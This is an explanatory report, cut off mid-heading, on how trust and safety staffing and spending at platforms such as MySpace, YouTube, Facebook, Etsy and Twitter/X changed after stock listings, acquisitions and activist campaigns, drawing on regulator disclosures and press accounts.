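# What happened to trust and safety spending at platform companies after stock market listings and changes of ownership, and what it suggests for AI developers

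## What trust and safety spending is and how a change of ownership could alter it

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for the staff, contractors and tools that an online platform uses to write and enforce its rules against harmful content and conduct. Some companies call this work "integrity". The term "trust and safety" dates from 1999 or earlier, and eBay was among the first to use it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 people now do this work worldwide.

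Platforms pay for trust and safety out of the same revenue that pays their lenders and shareholders. Since 2005 many of them have sold shares to the public, changed owners or faced investors who wanted lower costs. Each of these events gave someone a reason to review the safety budget. AI developers have now reached the same point. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and the platform X, listed its shares, as did Anthropic, while OpenAI postponed its listing. AI developers also employ people to prevent harm, which costs money and causes some delay.

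### Who does the work

Stamos (2026), in the Stanford course *An Introduction to Trust and Safety*, sorts the work into four areas. Policy and research staff define abuse and measure how common it is. Product staff and engineers test designs for ways they could be misused and build software to detect violations. Operations staff handle daily reports and decisions. Investigators take on the worst cases and answer police requests. *Key Functions and Roles*, published by TSPA, the field's professional association, gives a longer list that includes lawyers, data scientists and staff who reassure advertisers whose brands have appeared beside extremist posts. It notes that companies do not usually count this last group as trust and safety.

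Most trust and safety workers are content moderators, who check whether posts or accounts break the platform's rules. Most moderators work for outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs, often in lower-wage countries. According to Blackwell, a typical moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, with a few seconds for each decision.

How soon the effects of a budget cut become visible depends on which of these kinds of work is cut. If a company drops a moderation contract, its queue of unreviewed reports grows within days. Dismissing the engineers who maintain its detection software probably has no visible effect at first, but the software gets worse as abusers learn to evade it.

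### How to measure spending

Headcount is the most common measure of trust and safety spending because companies disclose it voluntarily, but it is also the easiest to inflate. Meta's reported total of 40,000 people working on "safety and security" includes both moderators and people with quite different jobs.

Spending would be a better measure, but company accounts seldom show how much goes to trust and safety. Income statements group costs by function, so moderation contracts may be counted under cost of revenue, engineers under research and development, and lawyers under general and administrative expenses. Even Roblox, which names trust and safety in its accounts, combines it with computing infrastructure on one line.

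The measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical company shows. Its safety budget covers only employees, who cost $120,000 each, and contractors, who cost $20,000 each. Over two years, the company grows quickly and moves work from employees to contractors.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on trust and safety | $100m | $120m | up 20% |
| Revenue | $2bn | $3bn | up 50% |
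| Spending as a share of revenue | 5% | 4% | down 1 percentage point |
| Employed safety staff | 500 | 400 | down 20% |
| Contractors | 2,000 | 3,600 | up 80% |
| All safety staff | 2,500 | 4,000 | up 60% |

The company can truthfully say it has 60% more safety staff, even though it has a fifth fewer safety employees of its own and spends a smaller share of revenue on safety, as a critic could point out. If abuse and revenue both grow in step with users, the share of revenue is the better guide, and the company needed $150m to maintain the same level of protection. If most of the cost is software that can be built once and run on any number of posts, a falling share may simply reflect efficiency. Neither assumption holds everywhere, so a claim that the company "cut safety" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

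Researchers can also estimate what moderation would cost. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 of the public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, then simulated a system in which software ranks posts and people review the highest-ranked. At $20 an hour for a moderator, adjusted for purchasing power, preventing 80% of users' exposure to English-language hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Doing the same in all eight languages they studied would have cost 7.9%. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of the exposure on average across the six languages with figures. These are simulated costs for one kind of abuse on one platform, and the team deliberately assumed an expensive review process, but they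 suggest that the invented company's 5% is neither trivial nor unrealistic.

### What regulators make companies disclose

Two bodies of law now force out some of the figures that companies would rather keep.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report on the people they assign to content moderation for the EU, by official language, and on those people's qualifications, training and support, as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that the duty applies to platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which report twice a year. In the first years, each company chose its own format. The first reports on a common template were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring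 enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

Platforms use the template, which the legal database Lexaris carries in full, to report how many moderators they employ and how many they contract, with totals in full-time equivalents. A moderator who speaks German, French and English appears in all three language rows but only once in the total, so adding up the rows gives too high a number. Companies must also describe how they counted, and their methods can differ. The headcount covers only moderators, so a platform could dismiss all its safety engineers without changing it.

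Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can send a company a notice demanding a report on its safety measures, including the resources it allocates to them, according to its *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025). The company gets at least 28 days to respond and must include commercially confidential information, though eSafety may leave that material out of the summary it publishes. Notices can be one-off or can repeat at intervals of six to 24 months. From early 2022 to mid-2026, eSafety gave 27 one-off notices and eight repeating ones (eSafety, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued transparency reporting notices to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite, and Steam* (2026), eSafety sent notices to these four game platforms in April 2026 that included questions about staffing, and a company that doesn't respond could have to pay up to A$825,000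 a day.

Because the regulator chooses the questions, it can ask separately about groups of workers that a company would lump together. eSafety's *Summary of response to non-periodic notice issued to X Corp. (Twitter)* (2024) reports that the number of safety engineers at X Corp., Twitter's owner, fell by 80% and the number of contracted moderators by 12% over the same seven months.

Legal notices do not always produce this information, however. According to eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, Google and Apple did not say how many trust and safety staff they had when responding to notices issued in July 2024. X Corp. left some answers to an earlier notice blank. The regulator fined it A$610,500, X Corp. did not pay, and by the end of 2023 both sides had gone to court, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

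The sources give different answers mostly because they count different things: moderators or all staff, employees alone or contractors too, Europe or the whole world, headcount or spending. The DSA's common template and most of the Australian notices came after many of the relevant listings and sales, so for earlier years there is little evidence beyond what companies chose to announce and what former employees told reporters.

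### Capital events and founder control

A capital event changes who owns a company or who can press its managers. The main kinds are these:

- In an initial public offering (IPO) a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A US company first files a registration document, usually an S-1, which has to set out the risks to its business. Some companies choose a direct listing, in which existing holders begin to trade their shares and the company itself usually raises no new money.
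- In an acquisition one buyer takes control of the company. In a merger two companies combine.
- A leveraged buyout is an acquisition that the buyer finances largely with debt, which the purchased company must then service out of its own income.
- A restructuring changes the company's legal form or its owners' rights. A company may, for example, become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.
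- In an activist campaign an investor buys a stake, often a small one, and presses management for changes, in public or in private.

Founder control affects all of these. Many technology companies issue two classes of shares, and the founders' class carries more votes. Suppose a founder owns 15% of the shares at ten votes each and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder then holds about 64% of the votes and could outvote an activist who bought every other share.

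### Four explanations of a change in spending

The simplest explanation for a cut in safety spending is that the listing or change of ownership itself causes it, through earnings pressure or debt. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and investors compare them with forecasts. Those results include the cost of moderators immediately but don't show the abuse that moderators prevent. At a company with a 10% profit margin, the 1.3% of revenue in the Twitter simulation equals 13% of profit, which a manager under pressure will notice. Debt creates stronger pressure because the company must pay interest however well or badly it performs. If a buyer put $1.2bn of debt at 10% interest on the invented company, the annual interest would equal its entire safety budget.

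Moderation professionals have described commercial pressure of this sort. Blackwell ran workshops with 33 of them, from companies and civil society, and found chronic underinvestment in safety, which she traces to business incentives. But a shortage that persists under every kind of owner is not evidence that listings or sales cause it.

A rival explanation is that safety spending depends on who controls the company. On this view, a founder with most of the votes can overspend on safety for years or cut most of it in a week, and neither the stock market nor an activist investor can do much about it. An IPO that leaves the founder in charge should then change little, while an acquisition should change spending a great deal, in whichever direction the buyer prefers. Spending should also shift when the person in control changes their mind, even without a capital event. Debt fits this explanation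 less well, because even a sole owner has to pay interest.

Alternatively, ownership may matter little, and safety budgets may depend mainly on scandals, advertisers and regulation. Blackwell quotes earlier work that describes safety teams as "most often born in a crisis". On this account, companies spend more on safety when harm becomes expensive because users leave, advertisers suspend their campaigns, a legislature calls hearings or a regulator threatens a fine. Spending should then rise sharply after such shocks and fall once attention fades, under any owner.

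The strength of the regulatory part depends on enforcement. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Tonneau and colleagues argue that fines on this scale already make moderation the rational choice if regulators impose them, but that enforcement has lagged. On their figures, if spending 1.3% of revenue would reliably avert a 10% fine, a company that cared only about money would spend it once it put the yearly chance of the maximum fine above roughly 13%. (The true threshold for Britain should be lower, since the 1.3% pays for English-language moderation worldwide.) A platform that has never seen a regulator impose a fine close to the maximum may well put the chance below that.

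The last explanation, contrary to the first, is that listing raises safety spending. An IPO can bring in new cash. Managers must also describe in the registration document what could go wrong, and US securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements in it, so lawyers and underwriters have reason to ask whether the safety team can do what the document implies. If this is right, much of the increase should come before the listing, while the company prepares for scrutiny. A direct listing should have a weaker effect because it raises less cash or none, and a leveraged buyout should have no such effect.

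More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. A company may spend more for two years after listing, then come under pressure to cut as growth slows and quarterly forecasts get harder to meet. Comparing companies is how to tell the explanations apart, especially those that had a scandal but weren't sold, or were sold without taking on debt.

### The comparison problem

Suppose that a platform changes hands and cuts its safety staff by 30% within a year, while similar platforms that kept their owners cut theirs by 10%. Some cause common to the industry would then account for 10 percentage points of the platform's cut, and the sale for at most the remaining 20.

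A wave of layoffs across the technology industry coincided with the best-known sale, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Citing a running tally, Blackwell reports that technology companies laid off nearly 760,000 people from March 2020 onwards, more than 660,000 of them after 14 April 2022, the day Musk announced his offer. A before-and-after comparison for any platform in those years will also reflect those industry-wide layoffs.

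Subtracting the peers' cut isolates the effect of the sale only if the sold company would otherwise have cut by the same percentage. That is doubtful, because owners often sell when a company is in trouble. If this one was losing money and would have cut 25% anyway, the sale accounts for five percentage points. Listings raise a different problem when a company expands its safety team beforehand to look respectable. A later cut partly returns the team to its normal size, but the comparison counts the whole cut as an effect of the listing and ignores the earlier increase that the listing also caused.

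The peers may not be independent either. If their managers saw the sold company cut its safety staff without disaster and copied it, the sale caused part of their 10% cut, and the 20-point ceiling is too low. Economists call this a spillover, and it is hard to rule out in an industry where every company follows a handful of rivals.

Comparing cuts to safety staff with cuts elsewhere in the company also helps explain them. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, is sold, and the new owner dismisses half the workforce but only 30 of the safety staff. Safety's share of employees rises from 10% to 14%. The safety team is weaker than before, and users may well be worse off, but the owner has cut it by a smaller proportion than the rest of the company. That looks more like general cost-cutting than a judgement that safety was not worth paying for.

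## 2005 to 2021: from small moderation teams to tens of thousands of safety staff

YouTube had ten moderators in the summer of 2006, and Facebook had twelve around 2009. By 2021 Facebook, renamed Meta that October, said it had 40,000 safety and security staff. Between 2005 and 2021 News Corp bought MySpace, Google bought YouTube, Facebook and Etsy listed their shares, and activist investors campaigned at Etsy and Twitter. Of these companies, only Etsy made deep cuts soon afterward, and there is no sign that those cuts fell mainly on trust and safety.

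### MySpace and YouTube under new owners

News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's media company, agreed in July 2005 to pay about $580m for the parent company of MySpace, a social network popular with teenagers. By the following spring, according to MediaPost's *MySpace Hires Head Security Officer*, the site faced a public relations crisis over police investigations into sexual predators. In April 2006 Fox Interactive Media, the News Corp division that ran MySpace, hired Hemanshu Nigam, a Microsoft executive and former trial lawyer at the US Department of Justice. Education Week (2006) lists his duties as safety, education, privacy programmes and law-enforcement affairs. Other managers had previously handled several of these duties, according to MediaPost, so the appointment was partly a reorganisation. It was also meant to make MySpace look safer to advertisers.

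The threat of lawsuits probably explains more of this than the sale. US state attorneys general negotiated with MySpace for two years and threatened to sue, according to NetFamilyNews' *MySpace & 49 attorneys general* (2008). In the second of those years, MySpace introduced dozens of safety measures, including a 24-hour hotline for the police. The two sides announced a settlement on 14 January 2008, and its principles appear in the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Safety* (2008).

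MySpace promised to respond within 72 hours to complaints about inappropriate content and to retain a contractor to find and remove inappropriate images. It also promised "more staff and/or resources" for reviewing photographs and discussion groups, according to LawFuel's *MySpace Deal Struck By Florida Attorney General For Greater Social Networking Safety*. The company accepted independent monitoring as well, according to an Associated Press story published by 6abc, *MySpace adds measures against predators* (2008). The staffing promise was unusual for its time, but the wording "and/or" allowed MySpace to meet it with software alone.

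Facebook signed a similar agreement with the attorneys general in May 2008, when its founder, employees and private investors still owned it. This makes it hard to attribute the promises to News Corp's ownership, though a large and well-known parent company may have had more to lose from a lawsuit.

News Corp later gave Nigam responsibility for safety across all its online properties while he kept his MySpace role, as TheWrap's *News Corp. Promotes Chief Security Boss to Broader Role* reported. By then users were leaving for Facebook. MySpace cut about 30% of its US staff in June 2009 and nearly half of its remaining workforce in January 2011, and News Corp sold it that summer for about $35m. MySpace seems never to have published a breakdown of these layoffs by function, so nobody can tell whether safety teams lost a larger share of their staff than other teams. The collapse of the business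 is enough to explain the cuts.

YouTube fared better under its new owner. Type Investigations (2016) interviewed Julie Mora-Blanco, who joined its moderation team in summer 2006. The team had ten members in a company of about 60, or roughly one employee in six. They worked in day and night shifts from a single sheet of instructions and watched a couple of seconds of each flagged video before deciding whether to remove it. Google agreed to buy the company that October for $1.65bn. In a blog post later that month, YouTube (2006) described a "little department" that also answered copyright notices and support email, so the department did not spend all its time on moderation.

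Mora-Blanco recalled that after the sale, YouTube extended moderation to Dublin and Hyderabad around 2008, partly to cover more time zones, and by 2009 the policy team in California had more than two dozen members. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) estimates that about 10,000 people were reviewing content on YouTube and other Google products by 2020.

Google's money and foreign offices may well have made this expansion easier. But users were already watching more than 100 million YouTube videos a day before the sale, and YouTube would have needed more moderators under any owner that wanted to keep advertisers. Facebook expanded its moderation on a similar scale without anyone buying it.

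### What Facebook's IPO changed

The size of Facebook's safety staff before its IPO depends on who is counted. Consumerist's *On The Beat With Facebook's Pornhounds* (2009), citing Newsweek, reports that 150 of the company's 850 employees (18%) worked in User Operations, the division that tracked down violations of its rules, in 2009. But Dave Willner, who joined in 2008 and later led Facebook's content policy, told Barrett that he worked in a team of 12 moderators. The larger figure probably includes customer support.

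By 2010, user reports of spam, pornography and violence had outgrown Facebook's in-house team, and the company started sending moderation work to contractors. This was the most important change in its moderation before the IPO, and it had nothing to do with shareholders. Willner called it "strictly a business-ops decision", and Barrett attributes it to lower costs and the freedom to expand or shrink the workforce quickly.

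Facebook filed its S-1 in February 2012 and listed that May. In a passage on user trust, Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2012) promises "significant resources" for privacy, safety and data security, and lists engineers, analysts, lawyers, policy experts and operations specialists as the staff involved. The passage also describes links for reporting abuse and an advisory board of five online safety organisations, but it doesn't give a headcount or a budget.

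It also doesn't mention contract moderators. Investors could have read about them elsewhere. In the same month as the original filing, a worker from the freelance marketplace oDesk leaked Facebook's moderation manual to the news site Gawker. The manual set out over several pages exactly what kinds of content to delete, according to Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012).

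In its risk factors, Facebook warned that hostile users and people with false identities could damage its brand, and estimated that false or duplicate accounts made up 5–6% of its monthly users. Privacy received much more attention, with 35 mentions in the filing according to the IAPP (2012), the privacy profession's association. Facebook had recently entered a 20-year privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission and undergone an audit by the Irish data protection authority. It had no comparable legal duties when moderating harmful posts, because a US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for most of what users publish.

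One of the four explanations is that preparing for an IPO makes a company examine its safety work. At Facebook, the clearest result of any such examination was a fuller account of risks that regulators had already identified.

In the prospectus, Facebook also told investors that they would have little influence, because Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, would control a majority of the votes through his own shares and voting agreements with other shareholders. It warned that it often made product decisions that reduced short-term revenue. It could afford to do so, having made an operating profit of almost $1.8bn on revenue of $3.7bn in 2011, a margin of 47%.

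Staffing didn't fall after the listing. By 2013, according to Willner, Facebook had about 1,000 moderators, most of them contractors, and more than a billion users. By 2016 it had 4,500 moderators for 1.7 billion users. Users per moderator fell from about 1 million to 378,000 in those three years, but the figure had already fallen from roughly 8 million in 2009, so the improvement began well before the IPO. Without a count from 2011 or early 2012, we can't tell whether the listing sped up or slowed the improvement.

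Advertisers had a clearer effect in these years. In 2013 campaigners protested against Facebook pages that joked about rape. Facebook first replied that the material did not break its hate speech rules, then reversed itself after some large advertisers threatened to leave. Brian Pontarelli, who ran a company that sold moderation software, told Type Investigations that many platforms would not moderate seriously until failing to do so cost them money. He had a commercial interest in platforms moderating more, but the 2013 episode fits his description.

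### Facebook's expansion after 2016

The rapid growth in safety staff began with a series of scandals. In February 2017 Zuckerberg admitted that the problems on Facebook had outgrown its processes for dealing with them. Three months later he promised to add 3,000 moderators to the existing 4,500, after an outcry over videos of a murder in Cleveland and of a man in Thailand killing his baby daughter. The Thai video stayed up for about 24 hours, according to Barrett.

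After Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election was discovered, members of Congress criticised Facebook for failing to stop posts from a Russian troll farm. CBS News' *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"* reported that the posts had potentially reached 126 million users.

On 1 November 2017, Zuckerberg said in Facebook's quarterly results, "We're investing so much in security that it will impact our profitability" (Facebook, 2017). He told investors on a call that he was "dead serious" and wanted them to hear the warning from him personally (VentureBeat, 2017). He promised to at least double security engineering in many parts of the company. He also planned to hire 10,000 more people to review content, according to Fortune (2017).

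Few chief executives of listed companies could say this without fearing for their jobs. Zuckerberg could, partly because of his voting power and partly because business was excellent. Telecompaper's *Facebook warns for drop in margins on increased security costs* (2017) reported that revenue in the same quarter had risen 47% to $10.33bn and net profit 79% to $4.71bn. If each of the 10,000 recruits cost $50,000 a year, a generous figure for contractors, the bill would have been $500m a year, or about 1.2% of revenue and less than 3% of profit at that quarter's pace. The engineering would have cost extra, but Facebook could clearly afford both.

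Facebook also had too few moderators who spoke Burmese, although it had 23 million users in Myanmar. In March 2018 United Nations investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of the country's Rohingya Muslims, which killed as many as 10,000 people and drove out more than 700,000. Barrett found that no more than a few of its moderators spoke Burmese during the violence, and all of them worked for contractors outside the country. Local groups had warned Facebook, but it did not act at first. Over the next two years the company arranged the hiring of more than 100 Burmese-language moderators and built software to detect hate speech in Burmese. Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, told Barrett that "it took a lot of criticism" before the company saw how serious the problem was.

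Worldwide headcount can also be a poor measure of moderation in a particular country. Facebook had been adding thousands of reviewers during 2017 while tens of millions of people in Myanmar used a version of the site that almost nobody could moderate. The company could easily have afforded a hundred moderators, so its failure to hire them earlier looks more like neglect than financial pressure.

Investors severely tested the policy only once, in the summer of 2018. On 25 July Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, told them to expect slower revenue growth and a fall in operating margins to the mid-30s percent over several years. The shares fell 19% the next day, erasing about $120bn of market value. Safety spending was one of several causes of the lower forecast, along with slower growth and investment in new products.

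Facebook kept hiring safety staff after the largest one-day loss of value that any US company had suffered up to then. In July 2018 it planned to double its safety and security teams to 20,000 by the end of the year, including 7,500 content reviewers, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). In December, Facebook (2018) put the totals at around 30,000 people and about 15,000 reviewers. The July figure for reviewers may already have been out of date, since it matched the target Zuckerberg had set more than a year earlier, and the company may have counted more broadly in December. The increase may therefore be overstated, but there is no sign that Facebook cut its safety staff.

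The table below lists the main counts. The figures for 2009 to 2016 and for 2020 come from Barrett, and the rest come from the company.

| Date | Content reviewers | Users per reviewer | All safety and security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 12 | 8.3 million | not given |
| 2013 | about 1,000 | 1 million | not given |
| 2016 | 4,500 | 378,000 | not given |
| July 2018 | 7,500 | not given | 20,000 planned by year-end |
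| December 2018 | about 15,000 | not given | about 30,000 |
| June 2020 | 15,000 | 160,000 | not given |
| 2021 | not given | not given | 40,000 |

Most of the growth in Facebook's safety staff after 2016 came in about two years. The number of reviewers hardly changed from the end of 2018 to the middle of 2020. Total safety staff, including reviewers, rose by a third between 2018 and 2021, while the company's annual revenue more than doubled, from $56bn to $118bn.

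Hiring may have slowed because public anger had passed its peak, or because software took over more of the work. Of the hate speech Facebook removed or covered in the first quarter of 2020, its systems flagged 89% before any user reported it. For bullying, which depends much more on context, they flagged only 16%. When Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent their moderators home at the start of the pandemic, all three warned that relying more on automation would cause mistakes. Software could therefore replace some moderators in 2020, but not yet most of them.

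### How much of its revenue Facebook spent

Facebook's first public cost totals, like its headcounts, were broad. In September 2021 it said it had spent more than $13bn on safety and security since 2016, or about 4% of its revenue over the period, whether or not 2016 is included. In October Zuckerberg said the company would spend more than $5bn in 2021, or just over 4% of that year's revenue. Facebook did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders don't know how much went on moderation and how much on engineers, data security or computing.

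The pay figures in Barrett's report can be used to roughly check the moderation part. In 2020 Facebook's highest minimum wage for contract moderators in the US was $22 an hour, while some moderators in Hyderabad earned about $3,300 a year. If all 15,000 reviewers had earned $22 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, their wages would have come to $660m, or 0.9% of 2019 revenue. The true wage bill was almost certainly much lower, though Facebook would also have paid for the contractors' overheads and profits.

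Barrett recommended that Facebook double the number of moderators and make them employees, and argued that it could afford to with a profit of $18.5bn. The doubling, at least, looks affordable, because even at the top US wage another 15,000 moderators would have cost less than 4% of that profit, excluding overheads. He also blamed the company's model of constant growth, driven partly by "an effort to please investors and the advertisers". On that view, being a listed company could increase the need for moderation as well as limit how much the company provides. The steady rise in staff after the IPO doesn't rule this out, because the volume of posts was growing too.

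By late 2021, nine years of public ownership had not led Facebook to cut its safety staff. Its founder held a majority of the votes, its profits were very high, and regulators and journalists kept returning to its failures. Etsy's experience shows what could happen to a listed company without a founder in majority control or very high profits.

### Etsy and the investors who wanted lower costs

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was one of the first companies to go public with a B Corp certificate when it listed on 16 April 2015, according to Quartz. The non-profit B Lab gives this certificate to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy was not a public benefit corporation, which is a separate legal form. It had only one class of shares, and its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, could not outvote other investors.

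Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of Etsy's shares, wrote to the board in March 2017 to complain about the falling share price and a lack of cost discipline. Its manager, Seth Wunder, objected to operating expenses that came to nearly a quarter of revenue, according to Technical.ly (2017), which summarises a feature in Bloomberg Businessweek. On 2 May the fund made its campaign public, asking Etsy to consider selling itself and to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, both of which Dickerson held (Fortune, 2017).

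The same day, Etsy announced that Dickerson would leave, that Josh Silverman, a board member who had run Skype, would replace him as chief executive, and that another director, Fred Wilson, would become chairman. The company also reported a quarterly loss of $421,000, compared with a profit of $1.2m a year earlier, according to Fortune's *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). Etsy first cut about 80 jobs, or 8% of its staff, Retail Dive reported.

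Later that month two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and urged Etsy to consider strategic alternatives, which usually means a sale. The three investors together held about 10% of the shares. More layoffs followed in June. Etsy cut 230 positions in 2017, or 22% of its headcount, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018).

The investors' pressure was one possible cause, and slowing growth was another. The board named a new chief executive on the day the campaign became public, so it must have been discussing the change beforehand, and it might have done so without Wunder's letter. But the letter had reached the board by March, the investors asked for lower costs, and the company then cut nearly three times as many jobs as it had first announced. The investors probably at least made the cuts deeper.

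The layoffs reached well beyond Etsy's social programmes. They included engineers and members of some of its more unusual groups, such as one called the "office hackers", according to the Businessweek feature that Technical.ly quotes. Silverman also disbanded the team closest to the company's stated mission, Values-Aligned Business, which oversaw its social and environmental work.

Etsy also gave up its B Lab certification. B Lab's rules required the company to become a public benefit corporation to stay certified, and in late 2017 the new management decided not to convert. The next summer, critics blamed shareholders for the loss of certification, the layoffs and Dickerson's removal in an open letter to the board, published by Oh My Handmade (2018). The letter is an advocacy document, and any chief executive would have had to decide whether to convert. Still, a management that valued the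 certification highly could have asked shareholders to approve the conversion.

None of this shows what happened to the staff who kept counterfeit and prohibited goods off Etsy. A buyer who receives a fake has an immediate reason to stop using the site, so a manager looking for savings might well keep the staff who prevent this and close a team whose benefits don't appear in sales figures. Etsy would then be better evidence of what happens to safety work that customers don't notice than of what happens to moderation as a whole.

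### Elliott's campaign at Twitter

Twitter faced an activist investor three years later. Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for such campaigns, owned about 4% of Twitter by the end of February 2020. It nominated directors and wanted to replace Jack Dorsey, a co-founder who was chief executive of both Twitter and the payments company Square. Dorsey owned only about 2% of the shares, and Twitter, like Etsy, had no special class of shares to protect him.

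The two sides settled on 9 March. Elliott and the investment firm Silver Lake each received a board seat, and Silver Lake agreed to invest $1bn. Twitter promised to buy back $2bn of its shares and to have a board committee review the company's leadership. It also set a goal of increasing daily users by at least 20% and speeding up revenue growth. Dorsey kept his job until November 2021. The published terms did not mention trust and safety or call for layoffs.

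Elliott's emphasis on growth gave Twitter different incentives from those Etsy had faced. A company that needs more users may neglect abuse in its hurry to launch features, or it may decide that abuse is driving users away. Twitter had reason to believe the second, because its previous chief executive, Dick Costolo, had written in a 2015 memo that it was losing "core user after core user" by failing to deal with trolls. Two former employees told Type Investigations that before 2014 Twitter had no engineers working only on harassment.

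It is hard to establish whether safety staffing changed after the settlement, because Twitter did not publish the number. According to Quartz's *Facebook is hiring more people to moderate content than Twitter has*, Twitter had 3,200 employees in 2017 and had never said how many of them worked on safety. Barrett put the number of moderators at about 1,500 in June 2020, three months after the settlement, but there is no comparable figure from before the settlement.

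Twitter's total workforce grew from about 4,900 at the end of 2019 to more than 7,500 two years later. Its next owner told eSafety, the Australian regulator, that Twitter had more than 2,600 contracted moderators alone just before the company was sold in October 2022. If the two counts of moderators are comparable, the number rose by about three-quarters in a little over two years. The pandemic, a US presidential election and the attack on the Capitol each gave Twitter more to moderate in those years, so the increase can't be attributed to Elliott. But Elliott, which had wanted to remove the chief executive, held a board seat for part of that time, and Twitter's safety staff apparently kept growing.

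## 2022 to 2026: Twitter's safety staff after Elon Musk bought it

On 27 October 2022 Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44bn and took it off the stock market. He renamed the site X in July 2023. Seven months after the sale the company had a fifth of its former safety engineers, and by the second half of 2025 it had about 40% of its former moderators. Regulators in Australia and Europe made the company disclose most of these figures, so outsiders know far more about these cuts than about those at MySpace or Etsy. The reasons for the cuts are harder to work out, because after the sale Twitter had a large debt, an owner who wanted looser rules and, within days, a shortage of advertisers.

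### The purchase and its debt

Musk and his co-investors put up most of the price, but about $13bn came from bank loans that Twitter had to repay. That was some 30% of the price, less than in a typical leveraged buyout, but Twitter had lost $221m on revenue of $5.1bn in 2021. The loans raised its annual interest bill from about $50m to an estimated $1.2bn, nearly a quarter of that revenue.

Musk said in April 2022 that buying Twitter was "not a way to make money". *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) lists his proposals to publish the platform's algorithms, loosen its moderation and reduce the number of spam bots. He acted quickly on moderation, and before the end of the year he had restored Donald Trump's account, dropped the policy against COVID-19 misinformation and disbanded the Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside organisations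 that advised the company. None of these decisions saved much money, so the debt doesn't explain them.

The debt has more to do with the layoffs. On 4 November 2022 Twitter dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Musk wrote that he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4m a day, or about $1.5bn a year. He did not say whether that figure included the new interest. If it did, most of the loss came from the purchase.

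Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, said that this first round of layoffs had cut only about 15% of his department and affected front-line moderators least. He resigned within a week. Later that month Musk told the remaining employees to commit to long hours or leave, and many left. In April 2023 Musk said the workforce was about 1,500, a fall of 80%.

### What X told the Australian regulator

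In June 2023 eSafety, the Australian regulator, sent X Corp. a legal notice with questions about online hate. Some were about staff numbers worldwide just before the sale and at the end of May 2023. eSafety published the answers in January 2024.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | down 30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | down 80% |
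| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | down 52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | down 12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | down 78% |

The 995 people left after subtracting the engineers, moderators and policy staff from the total of 4,062 can't be taken as the number of other safety staff before the sale, because X Corp. seems to have counted moderators inconsistently. For the Asia-Pacific region it reported 111 trust and safety staff and more than 2,000 moderators, so it can't have counted those moderators as safety staff. It probably did count moderators in the worldwide total, since Twitter had only about 7,500 employees and 4,062 of them are very unlikely to have worked on safety outside moderation. The percentage change within each row is more reliable, provided that X Corp. counted the same way on both dates.

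Twitter also became slower to respond to user reports. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the median response time rose by 20% for tweets and 75% for direct messages. The delays left direct messages more exposed, because Twitter relied entirely on user reports to find hateful conduct in them. The number of moderators, including contractors, had fallen by only 13%. That drop alone could have caused delays of this size, but so could worse tools or more abuse.

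X Corp. also told eSafety that, as of May 2023, it had no full-time staff dedicated to hateful conduct, though broader teams worked on it, and no tool designed to detect "pile-ons", in which many accounts attack one person at once. It had not tested whether its recommendation system amplified hateful posts. eSafety did not publish matching answers for the period before the sale, so Twitter may have lacked some of these things under its previous owners too.

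X Corp. had also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between late November 2022 and the end of May 2023, a number eSafety understood to cover Australia only. Twitter had suspended 194 of these accounts for hateful conduct, and X Corp. gave none of the 6,103 extra scrutiny after their return. Julie Inman Grant, the head of eSafety, said that cutting safety staff while letting banned users back made a more toxic platform "almost inevitable".

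X Corp. gave the staff figures under a legal duty, which makes them better evidence than a press statement. But eSafety found that several of the company's answers were wrong, irrelevant or seriously incomplete at the deadline, and issued a formal notice of non-compliance even though the company later corrected some of them. eSafety's *LOG 65 Document Set* (2024) includes a note of a November 2023 meeting at which X Corp. asked for time to seek an injunction against publication of the results.

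The 12% fall in contract moderators is the most doubtful figure. According to news reports in November 2022, Twitter ended the contracts of about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, including moderators. Cuts that large are hard to reconcile with a 12% fall, unless the company hired many replacements by May or the reports were exaggerated.

### Moderator numbers in X's European reports

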